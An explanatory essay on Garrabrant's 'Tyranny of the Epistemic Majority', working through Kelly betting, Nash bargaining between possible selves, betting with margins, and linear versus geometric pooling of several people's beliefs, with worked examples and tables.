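# Garrabrant's "Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority": Kelly betting as a way to divide stakes and combine beliefs

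## What the post argues, and the betting ideas it relies on

"Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority" is an essay on how a person who is unsure what is true should divide their resources among the possibilities. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of rational agents, published it on 22 November 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. He argues that each possibility should own a share of the person's resources equal to its probability, and that the person should act as steward for these part-owners. For bets, this amounts to Kelly betting, which means choosing the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of one's wealth. Gamblers and investors have known that rule since the 1950s, but Garrabrant's reason for it is unusual. He cheerfully describes the post as mostly "propaganda".

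The post is the second in a sequence of eight, seven of which came out on consecutive days, from 21 to 27 November. Garrabrant explained in the comments that he had planned to work on the sequence in December, but rushed to work on it for a week instead because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed. He thought that effective altruists (people who try to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good) suddenly needed the ideas. He meant Kelly betting more as an analogy, to warn against staking everything on one option.

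The view that Garrabrant opposes had a famous adherent in Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which had collapsed within days, as Fortune (2022) reported on 10 November. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), quotes an interview in which he asked Bankman-Fried whether a follower of Bentham should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Sarah Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, discusses a 2020 Twitter thread in which he considered a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Someone with $100,000 who follows Kelly would stake about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would probably stake more like $50,000, because the causes he cared about could use trillions of dollars. No theory of stake sizes justifies spending customers' money,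 so the fraud needs a separate explanation.

The title describes what that view does to a person's less likely hypotheses. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and someone offers to take either side of a bet on it at even odds. A person who wants the most money on average will put every dollar on heads. The possibility of tails, at 40%, then has no influence on where the money goes, much as a party with 40% of the vote gets nothing in a winner-take-all election. It would get nothing at 49% either. The general name for the policy here is all-in betting: staking everything on the outcome with the highest expected return. (At even odds that is also the likeliest outcome. At other odds the two can come apart, as in Bankman-Fried's 10% bet, so the talk of a "majority" fits the even-odds case best.)

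Garrabrant accepts Bayesian updating, the standard method of revising beliefs in the light of evidence, though the title may suggest an attack on it. The person's 60% belief stays at 60% whatever they stake, and his bettors shift weight among themselves exactly as Bayes' rule requires. He combines two people's beliefs by taking the ordinary average, weighted by wealth, though some readers may expect a geometric one. If two equally rich people put heads at 60% and 10%, their combined figure is 35%; a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, would give about 29%. The geometric mean in his theory is of wealth across outcomes.

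### Beliefs, odds and logarithms

Probability here means a degree of belief. Giving heads a 60% probability roughly means regarding 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. A winning bet at even odds earns a profit equal to the stake, so a $10 bet on heads returns either $20 or nothing.

Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A person with $100 who bets all of it on the 60% coin ends with $200 or nothing, for an expected wealth of 0.6 × $200 = $120. If they bet only $20, their expected wealth is 0.6 × $120 + 0.4 × $80 = $104. Each extra dollar bet on heads adds 20 cents to expected wealth, so betting the full $100 maximizes it.

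Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. If the coin is either the 60% coin or a fair one, and the two seem equally likely, the odds start at 1 to 1. A head is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, so after one head the odds are 1.2 to 1. A tail multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

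The logarithm matters because it turns multiplication into addition. A person who repeatedly bets a fraction of their money multiplies their wealth by some factor each time, so the logarithm of their wealth is a running sum. If the terms are independent, their average settles towards a predictable value over many bets. The logarithm also falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so any plan with some chance of total ruin has an expected logarithm of minus infinity. It can seem unfair for one infinite value to decide the comparison. Ben Lynn, in *The Kelly Criterion*, answers this objection by giving the gambler a reserve that is never bet. With repeated all-in betting, the expected logarithm then falls towards the logarithm of the reserve alone, so the plan still looks terrible.

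### Kelly's long-run argument

The standard argument for the rule comes from J. L. Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly, who worked at Bell Labs, wanted to measure the value of a noisy communication channel to its receiver. He imagined a gambler who hears baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking even-money bets on the games. Each tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q.

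If the gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of his capital every time, then after W wins and L losses he has

(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

times what he started with. Over a long run the share of wins settles at q and the share of losses at p. His capital therefore grows, per round, at a rate whose logarithm is

q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives q/(1 + f) = p/(1 − f), and so f = q − p. For a 60% coin that is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20% of current wealth on heads each time. (The maximum growth rate, with logarithms to base two, equals the rate at which the wire transmits information in Claude Shannon's sense. This was the result Kelly was after.)

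Starting from $100, the Kelly bettor stakes $20. After a head they have $120 and stake $24; after a tail they have $80 and stake $16. A win multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. Garrabrant emphasizes that these are also the factors by which a head and a tail multiplied the odds in favour of the biased coin. The table compares some fixed fractions over 100 rounds. Its last column is for the typical run, with 60 heads and 40 tails.

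| Share of wealth on heads each round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Wealth after 60 heads and 40 tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $100 |
| 10% | about $720 | about $450 |
| 20% (Kelly) | about $5,050 | about $750 |
| 40% | about $220,000 | about $78 |
| 100% (all-in) | about $8.3 billion | $0 |

Expected wealth increases with each row of the table. Typical wealth peaks at the Kelly fraction, where it grows by about 2% a round, and a bettor who stakes double that fraction typically loses money slowly, even though the coin favours them. The all-in bettor's expected wealth of $8.3 billion comes from a tiny chance of an enormous prize. They have money left only if all 100 flips land heads, which has a probability of 0.6^100, or about one in 15 billion trillion, and the prize is $100 doubled 100 times. Kelly wrote that the highest expected value "would be little comfort" to a gambler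 who is probably broke.

Does this show that all-in betting is a mistake? The essay *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* contains a fair objection. Kelly's calculation picks the best strategy for a run in which heads turn up in exactly their expected proportion, and although most runs are close to that one, a plan that is best for the typical run need not be best when every run counts. Someone who really does value the ten-billionth dollar as much as the first will look at the table's middle column and go all-in. Constantin agrees that the sums come out that way. All-in betting maximises the expectation, Kelly betting does better in almost every long run, and the choice depends on whether one wants vanishingly improbable outcomes to dominate one's decisions. (She doubts that anyone's money is worth the same at every scale, even to charity, since a charity's first hire matters more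 than its hundredth.)

Kelly's claim was narrower than his reputation suggests. He showed that in a game that never ends, a gambler who follows his rule will, with probability one, get ahead of a gambler who bets any other fixed fraction of his money, and stay ahead. He left open how the rule compares with strategies that vary over time. If the game stops after a set number of bets, he said, the best strategy depends on how the gambler values having a fortune compared with being broke. The logarithm appears only because the gambler reinvests his winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest what he wins. That gambler should bet the whole dollar each week on whatever has the highest expected return.

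People do go all-in, even when there is little reason to on any theory. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The players were told it would land heads 60% of the time. Eighteen of them staked everything on a single flip, and 28% of the players went bust. Winnings were capped at $250, which made going all-in even worse. In simulations, a player who staked a steady 10% to 20% reached the cap about 95% of the time, for an average of nearly $240. Someone who staked everything on every flip would need four heads in a row to reach it, and would win about $32 on average. So all-in betting loses here even by the standard of expected winnings. The experiment is little guide to people who would knowingly trade near-certain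 ruin for a tiny chance of something enormous, but it does suggest that proportional betting is not obvious, since only five of the 61 had heard of Kelly.

### A case for a single bet

Garrabrant calls the long-run argument for Kelly betting very good but sets it aside. He wants a reason that holds even for someone who will bet only once, a case Kelly's theorem doesn't cover.

Garrabrant starts from the idea that uncertainty forces a person to decide on behalf of several possible selves. Before the coin lands, one possible self will see heads and another will see tails, and today's decision affects both. Garrabrant treats the first as a 60% stakeholder and the second as a 40% stakeholder. Putting everything on heads then means seizing the tails-self's share "for the greater good", as he puts it, because the heads-self is more likely to exist and be able to spend it. If each self keeps its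 share, the net result is the same $20 bet on heads that Kelly's growth rate gives.

Kelly betting maximises the geometric expectation of wealth. The geometric expectation of a quantity is its probability-weighted geometric mean, found by raising each possible value to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. For the $20 bet it is 120^0.6 × 80^0.4, or about $102.03, compared with $100 for not betting. Going all-in gives 200^0.6 × 0^0.4, which is zero because one of the factors is zero. Maximising the geometric expectation is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm, because the expected logarithm is the logarithm of the geometric expectation. Garrabrant prefers the geometric version because its answer is in dollars, which are easier to interpret than log-dollars. The sequence is named after this idea. In *Geometric Rationality* (2022), Garrabrant uses the phrase for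 a cluster of techniques that tend to maximise geometric expectations, including Kelly betting and Nash bargaining.

Nash bargaining links the average to fairness. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950 as a way for parties with different interests to settle on one option. They choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each would get without a deal. Two people who can share $100 if they agree, and who otherwise get nothing, will split it evenly, because 50 × 50 is the largest possible product. If one of them would have had $20 anyway, that person gets $60 and the other $40, a gain of $40 each. Parties can also have unequal weights, used as exponents on their gains, which gives the product the same form as a geometric expectation. In Garrabrant's version, the parties are the possible selves, the weights are their probabilities,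 and the disagreement point is having no money.

Kelly proved a theorem about long games, so one can dispute only whether it matters. Garrabrant's argument instead depends on the reader accepting that a self who may never exist has a claim on money now. He acknowledges that someone who wants to maximise expected value should put the whole $100 on heads. He suggests that "maybe it is better" to think of the tails-self as a rightful owner, but he offers no proof that a reader who doesn't care about fairness between outcomes is wrong.

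A person who does accept it still has to decide how to split a stake between the outcomes, including when the odds are poor. If several people share the stake, they need a way to combine their beliefs and to shift weight among themselves as results come in. A further question is whether to bet less than the rule recommends.

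## Splitting one stake between the possible outcomes

Someone has $100 and can bet at even odds on a coin with a 60% chance of landing heads. Under Garrabrant's rule, they first give each possible self a share of the money equal to its probability, so the heads-self gets $60 and the tails-self gets $40. Each self then bets its whole share on the outcome in which it exists. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, because whatever one wins the other loses. The person can therefore skip those bets, keep $80 in cash and bet $20 on heads. They end with $120 if the coin lands heads or $80 if it lands tails, which is double the share of the self that exists in that outcome.

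Kelly's long-run calculation gave the same 20%, and it carries over to a single bet. If the person stakes x dollars on heads, the expected logarithm of their wealth is

0.6 ln(100 + x) + 0.4 ln(100 − x).

This is highest where 0.6/(100 + x) = 0.4/(100 − x), which gives x = 20. At even odds the Kelly stake is always the difference between the two selves' shares.

Garrabrant leaves it as an exercise to explain why the two methods agree. One explanation starts with a person who has to bet everything, putting a dollars on heads and 100 − a on tails. They end with 2a or 2(100 − a), so the expected logarithm is 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln(100 − a) + ln 2. The payout only adds a constant, so it doesn't affect the best a, which is 60. Different payouts on the two sides would also only add a constant, so someone who must bet everything should split it in proportion to their beliefs, whatever the odds. At even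 odds, having to bet everything is no handicap, because betting a dollar on each side always returns $2, the same as keeping the money.

### When the bookmaker takes a margin

Real bookmakers offer worse terms, so Garrabrant next supposes that a winning bet earns only 95 cents for each dollar staked. If the selves still bet separately, the heads-self turns its $60 into $117 if the coin lands heads, and the tails-self turns its $40 into $78 if it lands tails. Betting a dollar on each side now loses 5 cents however the coin lands, and the selves' bets overlap by $40, so they waste $2. If they cancelled the overlap and staked only $20 on heads, they would have $119 after heads or $80 after tails, which is $2 more in either case.

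They could also do better than separate betting with any other stake on heads between $17.89 and $22. At $22 the heads-self gets the whole benefit and ends with $120.90, while the tails-self still has $78. At $17.89 it is the other way round. Garrabrant needs some way to choose, and he has the selves Nash bargain. Each self values money linearly and would have nothing without a deal, so they maximise

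(100 + 0.95x)^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4.

The logarithm of this product is the expected logarithm of wealth, so the bargain leads back to Kelly betting. In *The Geometric Expectation*, another post in the sequence, Garrabrant describes Nash bargaining as maximising a geometric expectation while unsure who one is. Here, being unsure about the coin amounts to the same thing. The logarithm comes entirely from the bargaining rule, because neither self cares less about its hundredth dollar than its first. (Bargainers sometimes have to randomise between options to reach a fair compromise. These two can compromise on the size of the bet.)

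Setting the derivative of the expected logarithm to zero gives 0.57/(100 + 0.95x) = 0.4/(100 − x), so x = 17/0.95, or about $17.89. The person ends with $117 after heads or about $82.11 after tails. The heads-self has the same amount as if the two had bet separately, and the tails-self gets the whole gain of about $4.11.

That looks lopsided for a fair bargain, but it makes more sense if the selves bet with each other before going to the bookmaker. Suppose the heads-self accepts the same terms from the tails-self as from the bookmaker. It stakes $42.11 against the tails-self's $40 and bets its remaining $17.89 with the bookmaker. If the coin lands heads, the heads-self wins $40 from the tails-self and $17 from the bookmaker, which brings its total to $117. If the coin lands tails, the tails-self adds $42.11 to its own $40. The tails-self can insist on these terms because it can't cover everything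 the heads-self wants to bet, and the heads-self can only take the rest to the bookmaker.

The size of the bet also depends on the weights. With equal weights and even odds, the selves would maximise (100 + x)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 0, so they would not bet.

### Other odds and more than two outcomes

One commenter warned that the simple splitting story works only if someone offers both sides of every event at the same odds. Another asked whether Nash bargaining could save it otherwise, for instance when a person can bet only on heads. It can. If a winning bet earns b dollars for each dollar staked, a person who stakes a fraction f of their wealth maximises p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), and the answer is

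f = p − (1 − p)/b.

The odds on the other side don't appear in the formula, so they matter only if they are good enough to be worth taking. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) gives the formula in the equivalent form (bp − (1 − p))/b, and notes that a Kelly bettor makes no bet when it is negative. It is negative when p is below 1/(1 + b), which is 50% at even odds and about 51.3% with the 95-cent payout. The same threshold applies to tails, so a person who puts heads between 48.7% and 51.3% should not bet. At 51%, selves who bet separately would lose money either way, turning $100 into $99.45 on heads or $95.55 on tails.

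The commenter's warning is a little too strict, because the two sides can have different odds as long as the bookmaker takes no margin. Suppose heads pays 2 to 1 and tails pays 1 to 2. If the coin lands heads, the heads-self turns $60 into $180. If it lands tails, the tails-self turns $40 into $60. The Kelly formula gives a stake of 0.6 − 0.4/2, or 40%, and betting $40 on heads while keeping the other $60 also leaves $180 after heads and $60 after tails.

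*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, reaches the same formula by having one self pay the other not to bet. In this example, the tails-self would have won $20 by betting, so the heads-self pays it $20 to abstain and has $40 left to stake. In general, the payment is (1 − p)/b of the person's wealth, and subtracting it from the heads-self's share p leaves the Kelly fraction.

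This derivation assumes that the odds on the two sides are reciprocals, and therefore that there is no margin. With the 95-cent payout, the tails-self would have won $38. If the heads-self pays it $38, the heads-self has $22 left to stake, and the tails-self ends with the same $78 it would have had anyway. The Kelly stake requires a payment of $42.11 instead. The formula still holds with a margin, but the payment no longer equals what the other self would have won.

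Long (2026), in *Single-Event Multinomial Full Kelly via Implicit State Positions*, gives an explanation that does cover margins. Cash is worth the same whatever happens, so holding it is like having a bet on every outcome at once. After staking $17.89, the person in Garrabrant's example has $82.11 in cash. To collect $82.11 from the bookmaker after a head, they would have had to stake $42.11. Their cash therefore counts as a $42.11 bet on heads, and with the actual $17.89 the total is $60. The heads-self still has its full share, most of it held as cash. (Long calls the result standard and offers only a shorter proof.)

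This total is easy to confuse with the amount to hand over to the bookmaker. A commenter on Garrabrant's post compared two bets with the same expected return, $1.40 for each dollar staked. One has a two-thirds chance of returning 2.1 times the stake, and the other has a one-third chance of returning 4.2 times the stake. The commenter took the recommended stakes to be two-thirds and one-third of a person's money, but the Kelly formula gives about 36% and 12.5%. The commenter was still right that a Kelly bettor treats the two bets differently, while someone who looks only at expected return is indifferent between them.

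With more than two outcomes, a Kelly bettor may even bet on something that loses money on average. Take a race between three horses.

| Horse | Probability | Return on a winning $1 stake | Average return on $1 | Kelly stake from $100 | Final wealth if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $2.50 | $1.25 | $20 | $125 |
| B | 30% | $3.00 | $0.90 | $5 | $90 |
| C | 20% | $3.00 | $0.60 | $0 | $75 |

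Long's method is to go through the horses from highest average return to lowest, adding each one if its average return per dollar is higher than the fraction of wealth still in cash. All the money starts in cash, so Horse A passes with a return of $1.25. If A were the only bet, the person would keep about 83% of their money in cash. Horse B returns 90 cents, so it passes too, and the cash falls to 75%. Horse C returns 60 cents, so the person doesn't bet on it.

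The person also bets on B because the bet on A makes them poorer in every world where B wins, and a small bet on B reduces that loss. Someone maximising expected wealth would put the full $100 on A. I find this a clearer illustration of the stakeholder idea than the coin, where a Kelly bettor never puts money on the unfavourable side.

### Where the bargain starts

Some people think they already value money logarithmically, so that each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them. Garrabrant says that, on the long-run argument for Kelly betting, these people should not maximise the expected logarithm of the logarithm of their wealth. His own argument supports doing so, because the bargaining selves bargain over utility, which for these people is already logarithmic in wealth.

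He works with the logarithm of one dollar plus wealth, so that having no money gives a utility of zero. At even odds, the selves on the 60% coin then maximise

0.6 ln(ln(101 + x)) + 0.4 ln(ln(101 − x)),

and the best stake is about $17 instead of $20. The difference shrinks as people get richer. Someone with $1 million would stake about 18.7% of it, close to the usual 20%.

Garrabrant isn't sure that he endorses going this far, though he calls it "not entirely crazy". It would cost him compositionality, the property that people's separate bets add up to the bet they would make as one agent. He also doesn't know how he would tell by introspection whether he really has logarithmic preferences or has just absorbed the habits of a Kelly bettor. (He thinks that utilities are bounded in any case, which rules out a true logarithm.)

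A commenter suggested that the selves might be less cautious with a different disagreement point, where each starts with control of money in proportion to its probability instead of with nothing. This could mean that, if talks fail, each self bets its own share. At even odds that gives them $120 and $80, and neither can then gain without the other losing, so they stay with the $20 bet even if they value money logarithmically. The change therefore does make them less cautious, at least at even odds.

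It no longer gives the Kelly bet once there is a margin. The table shows what selves who value money linearly would agree to from three starting points.

| If the selves fail to agree | Stake on heads at even odds | Stake on heads with the 95-cent payout |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has any money | $20 | $17.89 |
| Each bets its own share | $20 | $20.36 |
| Nobody bets, and each has $100 | $0 | $0 |

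Garrabrant's derivation depends heavily on the selves starting from no money. If they instead start by keeping their money, as in the last row, the tails-self can veto any bet on heads, and nobody ever bets on a coin. Yet that starting point may seem the most natural, since a person who can't decide usually just keeps their money. Garrabrant defends starting from nothing on the grounds that quantities like dollars have a natural zero. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* argues that this is unsatisfying, because a person's stock of dollars can still go down even if it can't go below zero. Someone who already accepts Kelly betting will probably find the bargain a helpful way to think about it, but a sceptic can reasonably ask why the selves should bargain as if they had no money.

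### Whether an outcome can own money

A sceptic can also deny that the tails-self owns any of the money. Before the flip, one person holds the whole $100. If they bet it all and lose, they have lost their own money and robbed no one. Garrabrant also has the selves value money linearly. If they had to choose before learning which of them would exist, they would prefer the all-in bet because it is worth more on average, and the tails-self would have a complaint only after the coin landed.

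Garrabrant acknowledges that a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in the hands of the heads-self, who "exists 1.5 times as much", but he objects to all-in betting because wealth can't move between worlds. He says it would be fine to have all the money in one very improbable world if a person could send some of it to the others. He compares all-in betting to maximising total utility among people, which may mean giving everything to a "utility monster", a being who gets far more out of resources than anyone else.

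This is a good reply to someone who defends all-in betting as though the winners could compensate the losers. But a committed expected-value maximiser doesn't assume that. They count a dollar in a 60% world as worth 60 cents and need no further justification. The single rich world among countless poor ones also comes from repeated bets, and Garrabrant wants an argument that works for a single bet. One all-in bet on this coin has a 40% chance of leaving the person broke, a risk they may accept for the higher average.

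When a person can make many bets at once, the winning bets can compensate for the losing ones. Suppose they could put $1 on each of a hundred independent coins, each with a 60% chance of landing heads. They would come out ahead about 97% of the time. A Kelly bettor would stake nearly the whole $100 on these terms, because almost all of their possible selves would end up richer.

The same disagreement came up over *Geometric UDT*, a later LessWrong post that borrows from Garrabrant's sequence. It imagines a powerful AI system whose makers think humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows. Rainbows are slightly easier to make, and under each hypothesis, value depends on what happens in every possible world, including those where the other hypothesis is true. A system that fixed its policy in advance to maximise expected value would make only rainbows, even after learning that people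 wanted puppies. The post instead proposes bargaining between the two hypotheses. The disagreement point, or the outcome if bargaining fails, is what a system that learned from evidence would do, so a hypothesis gets more control as it becomes more probable.

A commenter objected that, on these assumptions, making only rainbows is the right answer, because rainbows are easier to make. Garrabrant replied that this would be an avoidable catastrophe if people in fact love puppies, but conceded that the system should maximise rainbows if an even split between puppies and rainbows is what people actually prefer, rather than a sign that they are unsure of their true values.

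The argument for fairness is weaker for the coin bet than for the puppies and rainbows example. Someone who values only rainbows gets nothing from puppies, whereas the heads-self and the tails-self both want money and disagree only about which world it should be in.

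## Combining several people's beliefs and updating their weights

Unlike the heads-self and the tails-self, who share one person's beliefs, the people in Garrabrant's next example disagree. Garrabrant has $100 and gives heads a 60% probability, so at even odds he bets $20 on heads. A fictional friend called Kelly also has $100, but she gives tails a 90% probability and bets $80 on tails. A second friend, Marge, has $200. She knows little about coins, but she knows what the other two believe and thinks they are equally likely to be right. She therefore averages their probabilities of tails, 40% and 90%, to get 65%, and bets $60 on tails.

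Garrabrant and Kelly's bets also come to a net $60 on tails. Together they bet as one agent would with their pooled wealth and averaged beliefs, a property called compositionality. All-in betting lacks this property. Garrabrant would put $100 on heads and Kelly $100 on tails, for a net bet of zero, while Marge would put $200 on tails.

The table shows what happens if the coin lands heads and they all bet again.

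| | Wealth | Probability of heads | Bet | Wealth after a head | New probability of heads | Next bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | $100 | 60% | $20 on heads | $120 | 60% | $24 on heads |
| Kelly | $100 | 10% | $80 on tails | $20 | 10% | $16 on tails |
| The two together | $200 | 35% | $60 on tails | $140 | 37/70 | $8 on heads |
| Marge | $200 | 35% | $60 on tails | $140 | 37/70 | $8 on heads |

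Marge updates by Bayes' rule. Garrabrant thought heads was six times as probable as Kelly did, so Marge now gives his view six times the weight of Kelly's. Her new probability of heads is 6/7 × 60% + 1/7 × 10%, which is 37/70, or about 53%. Garrabrant and Kelly keep their original beliefs, but their bet has left them with $120 and $20, which is also a ratio of 6 to 1.

### Why the bets add up

This works for any number of people and outcomes, as long as the bookmaker takes no margin. Holding cash is then equivalent to betting on every outcome at once, so we can treat each person as betting all their wealth in proportion to their beliefs. If person i has wealth Wᵢ and gives outcome j a probability pᵢⱼ, they bet Wᵢpᵢⱼ on it.

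The group's total bet on outcome j is the sum of these amounts. Dividing it by the group's total wealth gives the average of the members' probabilities, weighted by wealth. A single bettor with all the money and that average belief would bet the same amount on j, which proves compositionality.

Now suppose outcome j happens, and each dollar on it returns R dollars. Person i ends with R × Wᵢpᵢⱼ. Everyone's money has the same factor R, so it cancels when one works out person i's share of the group's wealth:

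new share of i = Wᵢpᵢⱼ / (W₁p₁ⱼ + W₂p₂ⱼ + …).

This is Bayes' rule, with person i's old share of the wealth as the prior probability that they are right and pᵢⱼ as the likelihood. For the coin, R is 2, so heads multiplies Garrabrant's wealth by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and Kelly's by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

Compositionality alone is weak support for Kelly betting, because other betting rules have it too. If everyone bet half the Kelly amount, Garrabrant and Kelly would together bet a net $30 on tails, the same as Marge. Never betting is also compositional. But only betting the full Kelly amount updates the weights correctly. With half-sized bets, a head would leave Garrabrant with $110 and Kelly with $60, a ratio of less than 2 to 1, whereas Bayes' rule requires 6 to 1.

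### Markets of Kelly bettors

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* proved the averaging and updating results ten years before Garrabrant wrote about them, and it credits the averaging result to still older work by the economist Mark Rubinstein. Its traders bet with each other rather than with a bookmaker, and the price of a ticket that pays $1 on heads adjusts until the bets on the two sides match. That price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs.

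For Garrabrant and Kelly, the price would be 35 cents. He would stake $38.46 on heads at that price and she would stake $71.43 on tails. If the coin landed heads, he would have $171.43 and she would have $28.57, which is 6 to 1 again. Garrabrant describes a group's bets with an outside bookmaker in the same way, as one net bet with the bookmaker plus an internal bet that decides how much of the shared money each member will control. He suggests thinking of a single Bayesian as a collection of such bettors, with degrees of belief as their currency.

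The 2012 paper also limits how far the market can fall behind its best trader. It measures accuracy by log loss, which is the sum of −ln(p) over all the events, where p is the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Let L be the market's total loss and Lᵢ the loss of a trader who began with a share wᵢ of the wealth. That trader ends with a share of

wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ).

A trader's share of the money can't exceed 1, so L can exceed Lᵢ by at most ln(1/wᵢ). With 100 equally rich traders, L can exceed the best trader's Lᵢ by at most about 4.6, however many events there are. The average gap per event therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows, even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

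But the best trader may still be wrong. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues studied traders who bet repeatedly on the same kind of event and never revise their beliefs. If they all make full Kelly bets, the trader with the lowest expected log loss ends up with all the money, and the price settles at that trader's belief. In one simulation, the true probability was 60% and the two traders believed 30% and 80%. The second trader won all the money, and the price went to 80%. When both bet only 1% of the Kelly amount, both kept some of their wealth and the price averaged about 60%. A Bayesian who considered only those two hypotheses would also end up at 80%, so the equivalence with Bayes' rule still holds, but it is little help when every hypothesis is wrong.

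Wealth is also a poor guide to accuracy until enough bets have been settled. Marge's bet matches the pair's only because she trusts them equally and they are equally rich. If Garrabrant had $300, the pair would bet a net $20 on tails, as if he were three times as likely as Kelly to be right. Someone with $400 who trusted them equally would bet $120 on tails. How long betting takes to correct such a mismatch depends on how much the beliefs differ. A trader with $1 who knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time would typically catch up with a millionaire who believes 10% after about 18 flips, but if the millionaire believes 55%, it would take about 2,700. People also earn, inherit and spend money for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

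Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, rely less on accumulated wealth. AI language models wager on their own predictions, and the wagers are used as weights. Under the payout rule, a model's best wager is proportional to its own estimate of how far it will outscore the others on that question. A medical model can therefore have a lot of weight on medical questions and little elsewhere, which a single bankroll for all questions doesn't allow.

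### Bankrolls as a score

If wealth does come to track accuracy, one can use it to compare forecasters. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) does this for forecasts that change during an event, such as a team's chance of winning a game in progress. In one example, Bob puts the home team's chances at 80%, 50%, 50% and 80% at the start of the four quarters, and Alice puts them at 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. They made the same forecasts in a different order, so their average log loss is the same. But if each starts with $50 and they bet with each other every quarter, Bob loses $9.45 whoever wins the game, because each time they disagree, he adopts Alice's forecast the next quarter.

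Beuoy tested the method on a simulated game in which the first side to reach 100 points wins, if it leads by at least two. One model knew the true chance of winning each point, and the other had some fault. The table gives the share of 10,000 games in which the correct model got the better score. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the result, counted as 1 or 0.)

| Fault in the other model | Kelly bankroll | Average log loss | Average Brier score |
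|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 53% per point when the truth is 50% | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Assumes 50% per point when the truth is 53% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Drifts at random | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The bankroll does best against models that change their forecasts for no good reason, and it loses in the second row. Beuoy then tried 110 pairings of different point probabilities. After one game, the bankroll was the most accurate score in 50 pairings, one of the other two scores was the most accurate in 46, and 14 were ties. When the models carried their bankrolls over for 50 games, the bankroll was the most accurate score or tied in 108 pairings.

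These tests suit the method because one of the two models is always exactly right. The advantage also depends on forecasts changing before the result is known. With one forecast per event, the formula for a trader's final share implies that forecasters who start with equal bankrolls rank the same by final bankroll as by total log loss.

### Averages and geometric means

Taking a weighted average of beliefs is known as linear pooling. Geometric pooling, which uses the rescaled geometric mean, would put heads at about 29% for Garrabrant and Kelly instead of 35%. Someone with $200 who gave heads a 29% chance would bet about $84 on tails, but the pair's own bets come to $60, so geometric pooling is not compositional.

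It may seem odd that a theory built on geometric averages should combine beliefs arithmetically. Garrabrant gives the reason in another post in the sequence. Imagine picking Garrabrant or Kelly at random and letting that person's beliefs determine how likely the coin is to land heads. Then choose the probability q of heads that maximises the geometric expectation of the probability given to the actual result. This means maximising

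q^0.30 × (1 − q)^0.20 × q^0.05 × (1 − q)^0.45 = q^0.35 × (1 − q)^0.65,

where the first two factors come from Garrabrant's beliefs and the next two from Kelly's. The best q is 0.35. Their beliefs appear as exponents, and multiplying powers of q adds the exponents together.

The right way to pool beliefs depends on why people disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is exactly correct when one of several alternatives holds and each probability is correct for its own alternative. This fits Marge, who thinks either Garrabrant or Kelly has the right view of the coin. If she instead thought that they had started from 50% and each seen independent evidence, she should multiply their odds, which would give heads a probability of about 14%, lower than either pool.

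Geometric pooling suits some cases where people's evidence may overlap. In an example that Tammet and colleagues take from earlier work, two testers start with the same open mind about how often a system fails. One sees it fail on 12 of 20 tasks and the other on 18 of 20. The geometric pool of their beliefs is what someone would believe after seeing 15 failures in 20. Multiplying their beliefs is equivalent to seeing 30 failures in 40, which counts some tasks twice if the testers used any of the same ones. Baccelli and Stewart (2020) point out in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that when people start from a common prior, geometric pooling can match what a Bayesian would conclude from hearing their opinions, while linear pooling can do so only in trivial cases.

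Geometric pooling also handles evidence better than linear pooling when the weights are fixed. Suppose Garrabrant and Kelly both hear a report that is three times as probable if the coin landed heads as if it landed tails. They update to about 82% and 25%. With equal weights, the geometric pool is about 55% whether they pool before or after updating. The linear pool is about 62% if they pool before updating and 53% if they pool after. Linear pooling gives the same answer in either order if the weights can change with the evidence. Garrabrant would then gain weight for having found the report more probable than Kelly did, as he would if they had also bet on it.

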